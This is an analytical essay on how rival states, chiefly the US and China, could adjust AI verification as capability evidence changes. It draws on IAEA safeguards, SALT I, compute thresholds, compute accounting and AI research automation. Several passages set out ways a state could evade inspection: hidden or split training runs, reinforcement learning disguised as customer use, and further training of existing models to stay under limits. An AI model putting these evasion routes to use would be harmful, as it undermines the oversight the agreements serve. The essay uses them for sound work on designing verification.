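# Capability evidence that rival states would accept as a basis for adjusting AI verification

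## What an adaptive verification standard is and what evidence it needs

An adaptive verification standard is a rule in an agreement between states that makes the checks on each party stricter or lighter as agreed evidence changes. Under such a rule for artificial intelligence (AI), two rival states could start with modest inspections of each other's AI projects and move to intrusive ones if AI systems became capable enough to make cheating more dangerous. As of December 2026, this is only an idea, and no rival states have an agreement to verify limits on AI development. The United States and China have got only as far as plans for a channel to report AI incidents (VOA, *US, China plan AI incident channel*) and a November remark by President Trump about "joint guardrails", which came with few details (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*).

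*Verification* is the means by which one party to an agreement checks whether another is keeping it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe its tools as ones that give a party greater confidence that the other is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. Greater confidence is the most that any inspectorate can offer, so the parties have to settle how much of it is enough. That is the *verification standard*: how likely, and how soon, checks must be to detect a violation for the parties to be satisfied. For a violation of size $q$, a detection period $T$ and a required probability $p$, it comes to

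$$P(\text{detection within } T \mid \text{violation of size } q \text{ or more}) \ge p.$$

An *adaptive standard* lets $p$ and $T$ change, under agreed rules, when evidence about AI capability changes, whereas a fixed standard sets them once, in the treaty. This evidence is a *capability signal*, a measured quantity that the parties take to show what AI systems can do or how fast they are improving. The *trigger* is the value of the signal at which stricter verification becomes due. The *measurer*, who produces the signal, could be the developer of the AI system, a government institute, an outside evaluator or an international body.

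One existing proposal for AI companies has this structure. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wants outside evaluators to work inside the laboratories with continuing access to training. He also wants checkpoints that activate when a model shows specified dangerous capabilities. The evaluators would do the measuring, and the specified capabilities would be the trigger. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst who explains the plan in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, says current US regulation does not include it.

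An adaptive standard is useful because the states do not know how much a violation would be worth. A secret gain in AI might give one of them a decisive advantage that no later correction could undo, or it might give a few months' lead in a commercial market. In the first case, the checks have to catch a violation early and with near certainty. In the second, such strict checks would do more harm than good, because inspectors in a data centre are expensive and see things that the *host state* (the state in whose jurisdiction the measured system or data centre lies) would rather keep to itself. Evidence about capability may reduce the uncertainty, and an adaptive standard lets the states postpone strict inspection until they have reason to think they need it. To postpone it, they need *jointly accepted evidence*, meaning a measurement that each will act on regardless of what it thinks of the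 other's intentions. They would need no capability evidence if they accepted permanent inspectors from the first day.

### How nuclear inspection scales with the material

For decades, how often nuclear inspectors need to check a site has depended on the type and amount of nuclear material it holds. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear sites under agreements based on a model text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, which limits the purpose of safeguards to verifying that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

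The IAEA's 2022 Safeguards Glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), 25 kg of the fissile isotope uranium-235. These figures allow for losses in manufacture and differ from critical masses, which are the minimum amounts needed to sustain a chain reaction.

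The timing follows from the "conversion time", the estimated time a state would need to turn a given form of material into the metal parts of a weapon. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic about everything except the material. It assumes that the factories exist, the state has tested its processes, and the rest of the device is ready. In the 2001 edition of the glossary, the IAEA ties the time allowed for detection to the conversion time and derives target periods called "timeliness goals".

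| Form of material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium; 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, as pure compounds such as oxides | As above | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, in irradiated reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

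The plutonium in a state's stored spent reactor fuel falls under the three-month goal. If the state chemically separates that plutonium from the fuel, it falls under the one-month goal, and diplomats don't have to argue that the situation has become more serious. Negotiators would want an AI agreement to adjust verification in the same way.

The columns match only loosely. A month is longer than the 7 to 10 days that metal requires, so on paper a state could have its weapon parts before the goal requires detection, although the conversion time excludes transport and final assembly. Inspectors also don't aim for certainty. The IAEA's sampling plans for material accounting use detection probabilities of 90% ("high") and 20% ("low"), and the agency usually sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less. States have tolerated this approximate standard as long as it is the same for all of them.

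The scale is usable because the inspected state and its rivals accept both of its inputs. They agree on how to weigh plutonium and test its composition, and they accept a common estimate of how long a weapon takes to make. The estimate doesn't depend on judging the state's character, because it assumes the hidden factories exist whether or not anyone suspects them. The quantities and conversion times are also identical in the 2001 and 2022 editions.

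The standard can loosen too. Where the IAEA has concluded that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful activities, it may apply longer timeliness goals and lighter checks at certain facilities. It first reached this conclusion for a state in 1999. A site can also move from the three-month to the one-month goal at once, because the states agreed on that rule beforehand. Tightening the rules themselves was much slower. The agency began a reform programme in 1993, after undeclared material and activities were discovered in some states, but the Model Additional Protocol, which set out the new inspection powers, followed only in 1997, and each state then had to accept it separately. Because AI changes so fast, this delay is a strong argument for agreeing on the stricter level and its trigger at the outset.

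The comparison is weaker for rival great powers, because the full scale applies to states that have promised not to have nuclear weapons. The United States and China are recognised nuclear-weapon states with "voluntary offer" agreements, under which the IAEA picks sites from a list that each state draws up. Neither has submitted its whole nuclear industry to the kind of inspection that an AI agreement between them would presumably require for their data centres.

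AI also lacks an agreed counterpart to either input. A significant quantity for AI would be the smallest secret gain for which the parties could not rule out a decisive advantage, but there is no unit for measuring such a gain. Conversion time would be the time between a laboratory making the gain and its government being able to use it against a rival, and there is no past case from which to estimate it. Scher and Thiergart would ideally restrict dangerous development itself, but they use the amount of computation in a system's training as a proxy because, they say, the field's understanding of AI safety is too undeveloped.

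### A two-level example

As a simple example, suppose two rival states, A and B, agree to ban training runs above a certain size. A training run is the long computation in which an AI system learns from data. The states also agree on two levels of verification.

- At level 1, the states exchange declarations of their AI data centres, the chips in each and the work those chips are doing, and each state inspects a sample of the other's sites.
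- At level 2, inspectors are permanently present at every declared data centre.

When a reading of the capability signal in either state reaches the agreed trigger, both states move from level 1 to level 2. They return to level 1 only under a condition they have also agreed in advance.

An example with invented numbers shows how far apart the levels are. Suppose A declares 100 data centres and B's inspectors visit an independent random sample of 20 each quarter. Suppose also, generously, that they always recognise a forbidden run at a site they visit. A run that occupies one site for one quarter then has a 20% chance of discovery, which is also the IAEA's "low" figure. If the run lasts $n$ quarters, the chance rises to $1 - 0.8^n$, which passes 90% only in the eleventh quarter, after nearly three years. To have a 90% chance within one quarter, B would have to visit 90 of the 100 sites, which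 would make level 1 hardly less intrusive than level 2. Level 1 is therefore a reasonable standard only while a violation that goes unnoticed for a year or two would do tolerable harm, and the trigger should mark the point at which the harm would no longer be tolerable.

Dividing the run among five sites raises to about 68% the chance that at least one of them is in the quarter's sample. But inspectors then see less at each site, and Scher and Thiergart warn that training across many small sites may require inspectors to watch even fairly small data centres. Neither level covers data centres that A has not declared. For those, B would rely on its *national technical means* (its own satellites, sensors and other intelligence) or on tracking chips from the factory. Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips is more reliable than searching for hidden buildings.

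Both levels are feasible with ordinary methods. Scher and Thiergart judge that visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras could begin at once if the host state allowed access. Most of the more discreet technical alternatives, such as tamper-proof processors that report on a chip's work without exposing secrets, need years of development first. If level 2 depends on such equipment, the states have to build it while they are still at level 1, or the trigger may occur before the equipment is ready.

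### Response levels in place of a red line

A Chinese proposal from September 2026 comes close to this idea. It comes from Liu Chong, who directs a centre for technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing research institute with ties to the Ministry of State Security. *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, by the Newspim correspondent 최 (Choi), draws on the South China Morning Post and reports Liu's argument that AI is advancing too quickly for anyone to draw a clear boundary between safe and dangerous. He wants the United States and China to build a dynamic system that adjusts the level of response as the risk changes, instead of relying on abstract red lines.

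He would first have the two countries' governments, companies and researchers agree on common terms and criteria for risk. The countries would not need to align their industrial policies or share core technology or model parameters (the numbers that a system acquires in training and that make it work). His examples are questions that an adaptive standard would have to answer: how much independent action by an AI system counts as dangerous autonomy, which model behaviour counts as a security incident, and at what point growing risk should slow or stop training. The planned US–China channel already requires an answer to the question about incidents. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the two governments would have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

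Response levels still have the difficulty that Liu sees in red lines, because someone has to measure whether AI has crossed the boundary between one level and the next. The two-level example has one such boundary. Crossing it leads to more inspection for both sides instead of an accusation against one, which may make an uncertain measurement easier to tolerate. Adding levels would lower the stakes at each boundary but create more occasions for dispute.

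Liu's proposal concerns responses to risk in general. As reported, it contains no inspection scheme, so applying it to verification extends his argument. It is not Chinese government policy, although the institute's connections suggest that people close to the security services are willing to discuss the idea publicly. Choi reports that Liu wants American companies to take the lead in disclosing information about AI risk because many of the most advanced US models are closed to outsiders. A capability signal based on such disclosures would expose the United States more than China from the start.

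### Candidates for the signal

Three kinds of measurement could serve as the trigger in the two-level example. The most tangible is computing power, meaning either the amount of calculation that goes into an AI system or the stock of chips that could perform it. The trigger might be an amount of computation that no developer had reached when the states signed. Inspectors can count chips, so this measurement is the closest of the three to weighing plutonium, but better methods let developers get more capability from the same chips.

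Another candidate is the automation of AI research, the extent to which AI systems design and build their successors. It bears directly on the detection period $T$, because if AI were speeding up its own improvement, a state could pull ahead of its rival between two inspections. Both sides are concerned about this. Zhao told The Indian Express that China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, a guidance document from a national standards committee, lists self-improvement by AI among the risks. But the companies that do the research hold most of the evidence.

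The remaining candidate is the dangerous-capability test, which examines whether a system can do a specified harmful thing, such as breaking into a protected computer network. The trigger would be a score on an agreed set of tasks. Of the candidates, this test comes closest to measuring what the states fear. But the score depends on *elicitation*, the work of getting a system to show the most it can do through prompts, tools, training and computing time. A measurer who does little of this work will understate what the system can do.

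## The argument that rivals must accept the same evidence

States A and B will eventually get a reading that one of them dislikes, whichever signal they choose. Suppose a test of A's newest system reaches the trigger, so B's inspectors are due to move permanently into all 100 of A's declared data centres. A can let them in or dispute the test. The argument that the two states must settle beforehand whether A will accept such a reading has four premises.

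1. Under an adaptive standard, obligations change when a capability signal reaches its trigger.
2. The change costs at least one party secrecy or speed, so that party has a reason to doubt the signal.
3. No court can compel a great power to accept a measurement.
4. A signal that only one side accepts therefore either changes nothing or leads to a unilateral demand.

Rival states must therefore accept the same evidence before an adaptive standard can work. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) comes close to this conclusion from the opposite direction, by asking when an agreement should relax its limits. He observes that even when the condition for relaxing them is unambiguous, the states may be unable to produce evidence that all of them trust. But "trust" can mean several things here, and the argument doesn't need all of them.

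### Three things called trust

A state may believe that the measurer honestly reports what it found. It may believe that the method is sound, so that an honestly reported positive result usually means the system has the capability. Or it may have agreed in advance to act on the result.

A state can accept one of these without the others. A might think B's institute is honest but its test is badly designed. It might think well of both and still refuse the inspectors because it would lose too much by admitting them. It might also act on a result that it privately thinks is wrong. States already do something like this when they accept the IAEA's deliberately pessimistic conversion times.

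The argument requires only that states agree in advance to act on the evidence. Its last premise concerns what a state does after a reading, and a state that has bound itself can act correctly even if its beliefs are wrong. The definition of jointly accepted evidence therefore refers to action and leaves out belief. However, a government's opinion of the measurer and the method will decide whether it signs the agreement at all, and a small doubt about the measurer can have a large effect.

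### How doubt changes the meaning of a test

Suppose, for illustration, that before the test both states put the probability that A's system has a certain dangerous capability at 20%. (A's government may know little more than B's if a private company built the system.) The test is positive for 90% of systems that have the capability and 10% of those that lack it. The agreement requires level 2 once the states put that probability above 50%.

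B trusts the measurer. A suspects that the measurer always reports "positive", in order to get inspectors into A's data centres. If $r$ is the chance that A gives to this kind of rigging, a positive result has probability $r + 0.9(1-r)$ when the capability is present and $r + 0.1(1-r)$ when it is absent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

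$$P(\text{capability} \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{0.2\,(0.9 + 0.1r)}{0.2\,(0.9 + 0.1r) + 0.8\,(0.1 + 0.9r)}.$$

| Chance of rigging, $r$ | Probability of the capability after a positive result |
|---|---|
| 0% (B's view) | 69% |
| 5% | 61% |
| 10% | 54% |
| 25% | 42% |
| 50% (A's view) | 30% |
| 100% | 20% |

B moves from 20% to 69% and considers level 2 due, while A moves only to 30% and does not. A reaches 50% when the two terms in the denominator are equal, which happens at $r = 1/7$. A must therefore put the chance of rigging below about 14%, which requires a lot of confidence in an institute that a rival might control.

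The positive result also raises A's estimate that the measurer is dishonest from 50% to 79%, because an honest measurer would report "positive" in only 26% of cases and a dishonest one would in all of them. A's view of the measurer therefore changes more than its view of the AI system. Repeating the test doesn't help much. Even if an honest measurer's errors were independent between tests, a second positive result from the same measurer would leave A's estimate that the system has the capability at 31%. A positive result from a different measurer whom A fully trusts would raise that estimate from 30% to about 80%, which is one reason to test jointly, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear explosions in 1988.

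After a negative result, both states would lower their estimates to the same figure, just under 3%, because a measurer that always reports "positive" could not have produced that result. If A's own institute did the measuring, B would presumably fear false negatives and discount negative results instead.

A can disagree with B without accusing anyone of lying. If A thinks the measurer is honest but puts the false-positive rate at 30% instead of 10%, a positive result raises its estimate only to 43%, which is again short of the trigger. The two states may also have started with different estimates. A state that began at 5% would reach only 32%, even if it fully trusted the measurer and the method. So more trust would not guarantee agreement, and a trigger based on what the states believe is a poor one.

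The remedy is to make the test result itself the trigger. Level 2 then becomes due on a positive result from the agreed test, and no state has to reach 50% confidence first. But because of its suspicions, A expects a positive result 63% of the time, while B expects one 26% of the time, so A thinks the clause is more than twice as likely to bring in inspectors as B does. Before signing, A will hold out for another measurer or a milder level 2, or it will refuse. Distrust is therefore an obstacle mainly during the negotiation. If the states reach an agreement, the rule can work even if they privately doubt the results a good deal.

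### A calendar in place of a signal

Obligations under an adaptive standard change with a signal by definition, but states may not need such a standard. They could instead agree that level 2 begins on a certain date. No state could manipulate the date, and A's opinion of B's evaluators would no longer matter.

Finke's ratings partly support this. He grades several conditions for relaxing a limit on the computation used in training. A fixed time limit scores high on verifiability and precedent but low on accuracy, meaning how well the condition tracks the actual risk. I see no reason why a date should track risk better when it is used to make checks stricter.

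If AI progress stalls, both states pay for permanent inspectors they don't need. If it leaps ahead, they are still at level 1, where a forbidden run could go undetected for years. Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months, so even yearly steps would be coarse by comparison.

People can also plan around a date. Finke warns that developers who expect an agreement to lapse will use the remaining time to prepare, and that lobbyists can organise around the deadline. If verification were due to tighten instead, developers would be tempted to finish a forbidden run before the inspectors arrived.

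A calendar therefore avoids the need for shared evidence, but it doesn't adapt verification to actual capability. That may be a reasonable trade-off for states that can't agree on a test. A calendar could also serve as a fallback. Finke recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it, with a possible two-year extension if the parties can't agree on them. A and B could likewise fix a date for level 2 and cancel it only if both accept evidence that the capability has not arrived. The burden of finding evidence that its rival will accept would then fall on the state that wants to keep inspectors out.

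### Parallel safety work and cheaper checks

A state has less reason to doubt a measurement that puts it at no disadvantage. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) bases its approach, "AI safety in parallel", on such measurements. Each country tests and restrains its own systems for its own security, whatever the other does. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, expects the most important decisions to be made within the two countries and treats binding agreements between them as "a bonus".

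The two sides would still talk and exchange some methods of testing for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. They would share only techniques that add much more to safety than to capability. Sheehan thinks trust between the superpowers is unrealistic at present, and also unnecessary. He hopes instead that each side can become confident that the other understands the risks. A long technical conversation can reveal that understanding even when nobody believes the official assurances.

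There are signs that this can work. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an essay on the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's website, reports that South Korean rules and a Chinese standards framework both single out advanced systems at roughly $10^{26}$ calculations in training, and that a draft US bill uses a comparable figure. No treaty required them to do so. The US and Chinese governments also seem to be moving toward Sheehan's position. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

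Sheehan's plan is more realistic than an adaptive treaty given the state of the relationship in late 2026, but it covers only what a state would do anyway. A state that will forgo a large training run only if its rival does too needs to know what the rival is doing, and Sheehan says that American officials can't just take Chinese officials' word that they are testing for a risk. He concedes that his approach may not be enough. It could still help with the second kind of trust, since engineers who have compared their tests for years will have less to argue about when a result matters.

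Technology might reduce how much a state has to reveal when it is checked. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a scheme in which a state could show that its computations followed the rules without revealing their content. Equipment in its data centres would produce cryptographic commitments, short strings that bind the state to a piece of data without disclosing it. A neutral data centre, which both states had inspected, would later receive the real data, use the strings to confirm that nobody had swapped it, and run the agreed checks in private. If this worked perfectly, A would lose no secrets and would have much less reason to dispute the result.

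Harack and colleagues don't expect perfection, but they think such checks on data centres could be possible within a few years of serious effort. The engineering firm Amodo, which has an interest in the matter because it builds such tools, is also hopeful. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) gives the example of proving that the model running on certain chips has passed certain tests.

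A proof like that would settle whether someone ran the agreed test on the right model. A would still lose speed if level 2 delayed its work, and the proof would not settle whether the test was any good or who chooses it. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports the view of Cai Cuihong, a scholar of AI governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, that China would not accept being "folded passively" into risk-assessment frameworks that the United States alone defines. Engineers can't remove that objection, and some technical work deliberately leaves it aside. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of hardware-based checks, assesses technical feasibility but not frictions over sovereignty.

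### Agreement without a court

Few would claim that a court could force the United States or China to accept a test result, but a better objection is that this matters little. Great powers keep many promises that no court enforces, and Finke expects the damage to a violator's reputation to be their main reason for complying with an AI agreement. On this view, rivals who want an agreement badly enough will find evidence they can both accept, and even the best test won't help if they don't want one.

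Recent diplomacy fits the objection. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). They needed no common measurement for that. In an older case, the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, Finke explains that members were not yet sure enough to commit to specific measures, so they committed to researching them. But because AI moves so much faster than ozone depletion, he wants AI restrictions in force while the research goes on.

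According to Harack and colleagues, governments did not agree to ban chemical weapons until they had solved the problem of verification, which took decades. But they accepted a ban on biological weapons with no verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. Finke notes that the United States and Russia have since accused each other of breaking the biological weapons ban, and that the treaty has no verification system to settle the matter.

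With AI, a secret violation may matter little at first but a great deal by the time the trigger is reached, when goodwill is least reliable. So political will can come before agreement on evidence, but it can't replace that agreement.

Political will is also scarce. At the Asia-Pacific summit on 19 November, Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel covered by VOA that the modest results of September's summit may be close to the most the relationship can bear. Better evidence would not change this quickly, but it has sometimes widened the options politicians could consider. Harack and colleagues credit new ways of verifying missiles with helping to make possible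 the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. In 1958, Eastern and Western experts discussed how to detect nuclear tests before their governments had agreed to ban any.

### SALT I and national technical means

The first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement, SALT I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 26 May 1972, is the hardest case for this argument to explain. Its Interim Agreement barred them from starting to build additional fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles. Each side checked the other with its own satellites. The State Department account in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* mentions intensive research into ways of verifying an agreement without access to the other side's territory. No joint body took measurements, and neither government had to believe the other's photographs. If the superpowers could limit nuclear missiles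 without having to accept the same evidence, it is fair to ask why an AI agreement should require it.

One reason is that satellites can see a missile silo. Harack and colleagues make the same point about the naval treaties of the early twentieth century, which needed no cooperative checks because nobody thought a state could hide a fleet under construction. But satellites cannot see what happens on the chips inside a data centre. Spies and hackers may learn something about it, but Harack and colleagues think they are unlikely to provide reliable, continuing access to the details of all the computations in a rival's data centres.

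Evidence also had a smaller role under SALT I than it would under an adaptive standard. The treaty's limits stayed the same whatever the satellites photographed. A suspicious photograph could lead to a complaint, but it could not oblige the other side to accept stricter checks. Even complaints were contentious. *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative US think tank, lists some "special-purpose silos" among alleged Soviet violations and also labels them launch-control facilities. A satellite can photograph a new silo, but whether the silo breaks a ban on launchers depends on its purpose. If such a photograph had triggered inspections, Washington would have had to tell Moscow that American intelligence now required the Soviets to open their missile bases.

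Although the two sides had no common measurements, they had agreed on rules to protect each other's ability to measure. The agreement, as given in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes*, forbids each party to interfere with the other's national technical means, such as satellites, or to impede them by deliberate concealment. It also directs the parties to a Standing Consultative Commission, a joint forum for carrying out the agreement.

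SALT I does expose two faults in the argument. National technical means could supply a usable signal when what is being measured is large enough. Harack and colleagues think a state can independently track the broad pattern of a rival's investment in computing and electricity. If two rivals photograph the same enormous building, they have little need for a scientific panel to establish that it exists, though they may still disagree about what runs inside.

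The other fault is the claim that a signal only one side accepts either changes nothing or leads to a demand. B could also respond by redirecting its satellites, spending more on intelligence or leaving the agreement. Finke proposes a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances at four months' notice, a period he bases partly on the fastest recent construction of a frontier data centre. B can take any of these steps without anyone's permission, but it can't change A's obligations on its own.

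### The claim that survives

Joint acceptance is therefore necessary in fewer cases than the original conclusion suggests. If an agreement makes one state's duty to admit stricter checks depend on a measurement that its rival can't obtain alone, the two must decide before the result arrives which test counts, who runs it, and what follows from each result or from the lack of one. They can sign the agreement before settling all this, using a calendar as a stopgap, and continue their own safety work in the meantime. A state can even accept the rule while still suspecting the measurer, provided that it has considered the harm a false alarm would do and still prefers the rule to having no agreement.

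## Computing power and the automation of AI research as signals

Rival states need to agree in advance only on measurements they can't make alone, so it matters how much of each signal they can observe from outside. Computing power is partly visible from the buildings, power supplies and chips that a large training run needs. The automation of AI research is hardly visible outside the companies doing it. But the two signals are closely linked, because better research changes what a given amount of computing power can do.

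### Estimating the size of a training run

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. For $N$ chips with a top speed of $s$ operations a second, it comes to

$$C = N \times s \times u \times t,$$

where $t$ is the length of the run in seconds and $u$ is the utilisation, the fraction of their top speed that the chips reach in practice. Suppose A runs 100,000 chips for 100 days at 40% utilisation, and each has a top speed of $10^{15}$ operations a second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100 chip. Then

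$$C = 10^5 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times (100 \times 86{,}400) \approx 3.5 \times 10^{26}.$$

This is more than three times the South Korean and Chinese threshold of $10^{26}$.

A's developer can read these numbers from its own logs, but B has to estimate them. If B thinks that A has between 80,000 and 120,000 chips, uses 30% to 50% of their speed and ran them for between 70 and 130 days, its estimate ranges from $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ to $6.7 \times 10^{26}$. B also can't see how precise the numbers in A's calculations were, and many chips run about twice as fast with less precise numbers. With errors of this size, B can still tell a frontier project from a university's, but not whether A has just passed a trigger. B's estimate also covers the output of the whole site, which A may have used for one large run, for fifty small ones or to answer customers' questions, so it is only an upper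 limit on the largest run.

An inspector with access to the model could check the figure against the model's size and the amount of training data. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the data. A model with a trillion parameters and 50 trillion tokens would need about $6 \times 10^{12} \times 5 \times 10^{13} = 3 \times 10^{26}$ operations. If the two figures differed widely, the inspector would have good reason to ask what else the chips had been used for.

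### What each kind of check can establish

In the working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide B's task into confirming that the computation A declares is what A claims it is and confirming that A isn't doing more elsewhere. They describe six largely independent layers of evidence: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors for quantities such as power use, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. They treat satellite images as a less robust supplement. The table shows what B could learn from the more familiar kinds of evidence.

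| Evidence | What B could learn | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Where large sites are and how fast they are growing | What runs inside, and whether there are hidden or scattered sites |
| Power readings | Whether the chips are busy, and an upper limit on their work | Whether they are training a model or serving users |
| Chip production and sales records | How many chips A ought to have | Smuggled chips, and what any of the chips are doing |
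| On-site counts and cameras | Whether the declared chips are present and stay there | What they are computing |
| Logs of chip activity, with samples re-run by inspectors | Whether the declared work accounts for the chips' time | Work on chips outside the logs |

Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could tell training from other work by power readings alone if a state were trying to deceive them. Temporary access to the code would help, because inspectors could then record what each kind of work looks like. Scher and Thiergart find a physical restriction more promising, and it would require no access to code. Inspectors could let groups of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with anything outside the group. The outside connection would be fast enough to send text to users, but too slow for the much larger updates that chips exchange in training.

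The last row describes what Scher and Thiergart call "compute accounting". A keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors re-run part of the work in a data centre that both sides trust, and A then shows that too little unexplained chip time remains for a forbidden run. This is harder when the threshold for a forbidden run is lower. A's 100,000 chips provide 10 million chip-days in 100 days. At 40% utilisation, a run of $10^{26}$ operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days, so A can rule one out by accounting for a little over 71% of its chip time. To rule out a run of $10^{24}$ operations, which takes only about 29,000 chip-days, A would have to account for 99.7%.

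No inspectorate could do that today. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until much more research has been done. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need much less preparation, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

### The thresholds in MIRI's proposal

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, wants relatively strict thresholds. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes prohibiting training runs above $10^{24}$ operations. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The agreement would also require any group of chips equivalent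 to more than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in total in 2025) to be kept in a monitored facility.

The limit of 16 chips fits the thresholds fairly well. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach $10^{22}$ operations but nearly five years to reach $10^{24}$. Someone with a single unmonitored group could avoid the approval rule but hardly carry out a prohibited run, unless they linked it to many other groups.

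Scher and colleagues set the thresholds low because, they admit, nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. They allow for changes both during the negotiations and after the agreement takes effect. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and they want modifications to require few parties so that changes can be made quickly. If both founding members had to consent, though, either could preserve an outdated threshold by refusing to discuss it.

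### How a fixed threshold loses meaning

The faster developers' methods improve, the sooner a threshold becomes outdated. If those methods become $g$ times more efficient each year, a result that first took $C_0$ operations takes $C_0/g^t$ after $t$ years. A result that took $10^{26}$ operations would take about $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ two years later if $g = 3$, and about $2.8 \times 10^{24}$ if $g = 6$. An inspector still looking for runs of $10^{26}$ operations would miss a run of either size.

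Falling compute requirements would soon weaken MIRI's lower threshold of $10^{24}$ operations too. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about $5 \times 10^{24}$. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year ($g = 3$), a developer could reproduce DeepSeek-R1 within the limit after about 15 months. At $g = 6$, it would take about nine months. A system that first took $10^{26}$ operations would fit under the limit after 4.2 years at $g = 3$ or 2.6 years at $g = 6$.

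Nobody knows $g$ precisely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to fourteen months. That is a yearly factor of 2.8, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. After two years, a result that once took $10^{26}$ operations could therefore take between $3.6 \times 10^{24}$ and $3 \times 10^{25}$. The data also end in 2023, before developers began to devote so much computation to later stages of training.

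A and B could agree to lower the threshold by a fixed factor every year. But if A argued for 3 and B for 6, their proposed thresholds would differ by a factor of 32 after five years. A's developers would also know things about $g$ that B did not, because companies keep their best methods secret. MIRI's proposal would also restrict research into better algorithms to slow the erosion, which would require inspectors to monitor researchers as well as chips. Baker and colleagues accept the more general problem that even if inspectors can prove a model took fewer than a certain number of operations, someone still has to work out whether that makes it safe.

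### Computation after the initial training

The formula for $C$ also doesn't specify which operations count. The familiar thresholds date from when nearly all the computation went into pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now follow it with a good deal of reinforcement learning, in which they have the model attempt many problems and adjust its parameters to favour successful attempts. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on pre-training but expect that an agreement may eventually have to cover later training stages and *inference*, the running of a finished model.

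Reinforcement learning is harder to inspect because much of its computation goes into generating the model's attempts at tasks, which looks from outside like answering customers. Scher and Thiergart's slow connections, which are meant to allow ordinary use, would also let a developer generate these attempts on many separate groups of chips. The states would also have to decide whether a developer who trains an existing model further must count the operations already used to train it. If not, a developer could start from DeepSeek-R1, do $9 \times 10^{23}$ operations of reinforcement learning, and stay within MIRI's limit with a better model than anyone could train from scratch under it.

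Finished models can also do better with more computation per task, which no training threshold covers. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. If their work makes training more efficient, the inference computation that B's inspectors ignored will have raised $g$. This is one reason to measure the automation directly.

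### Code written and work led by AI

The easiest measure of automation is the share of code that AI writes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put it at more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its software in May 2026. This says little about the speed of research. If coding takes up half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole job becomes only

$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/10} \approx 1.8$$

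times faster, and even instant coding would no more than double it. The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. The amount of code may rise more than the amount of useful research, too, since cheap code encourages people to try more bad ideas. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, has tried to work back from Anthropic's code output to the gain in research, but he notes that some of his colleagues disagree with both his assumptions and his conclusion.

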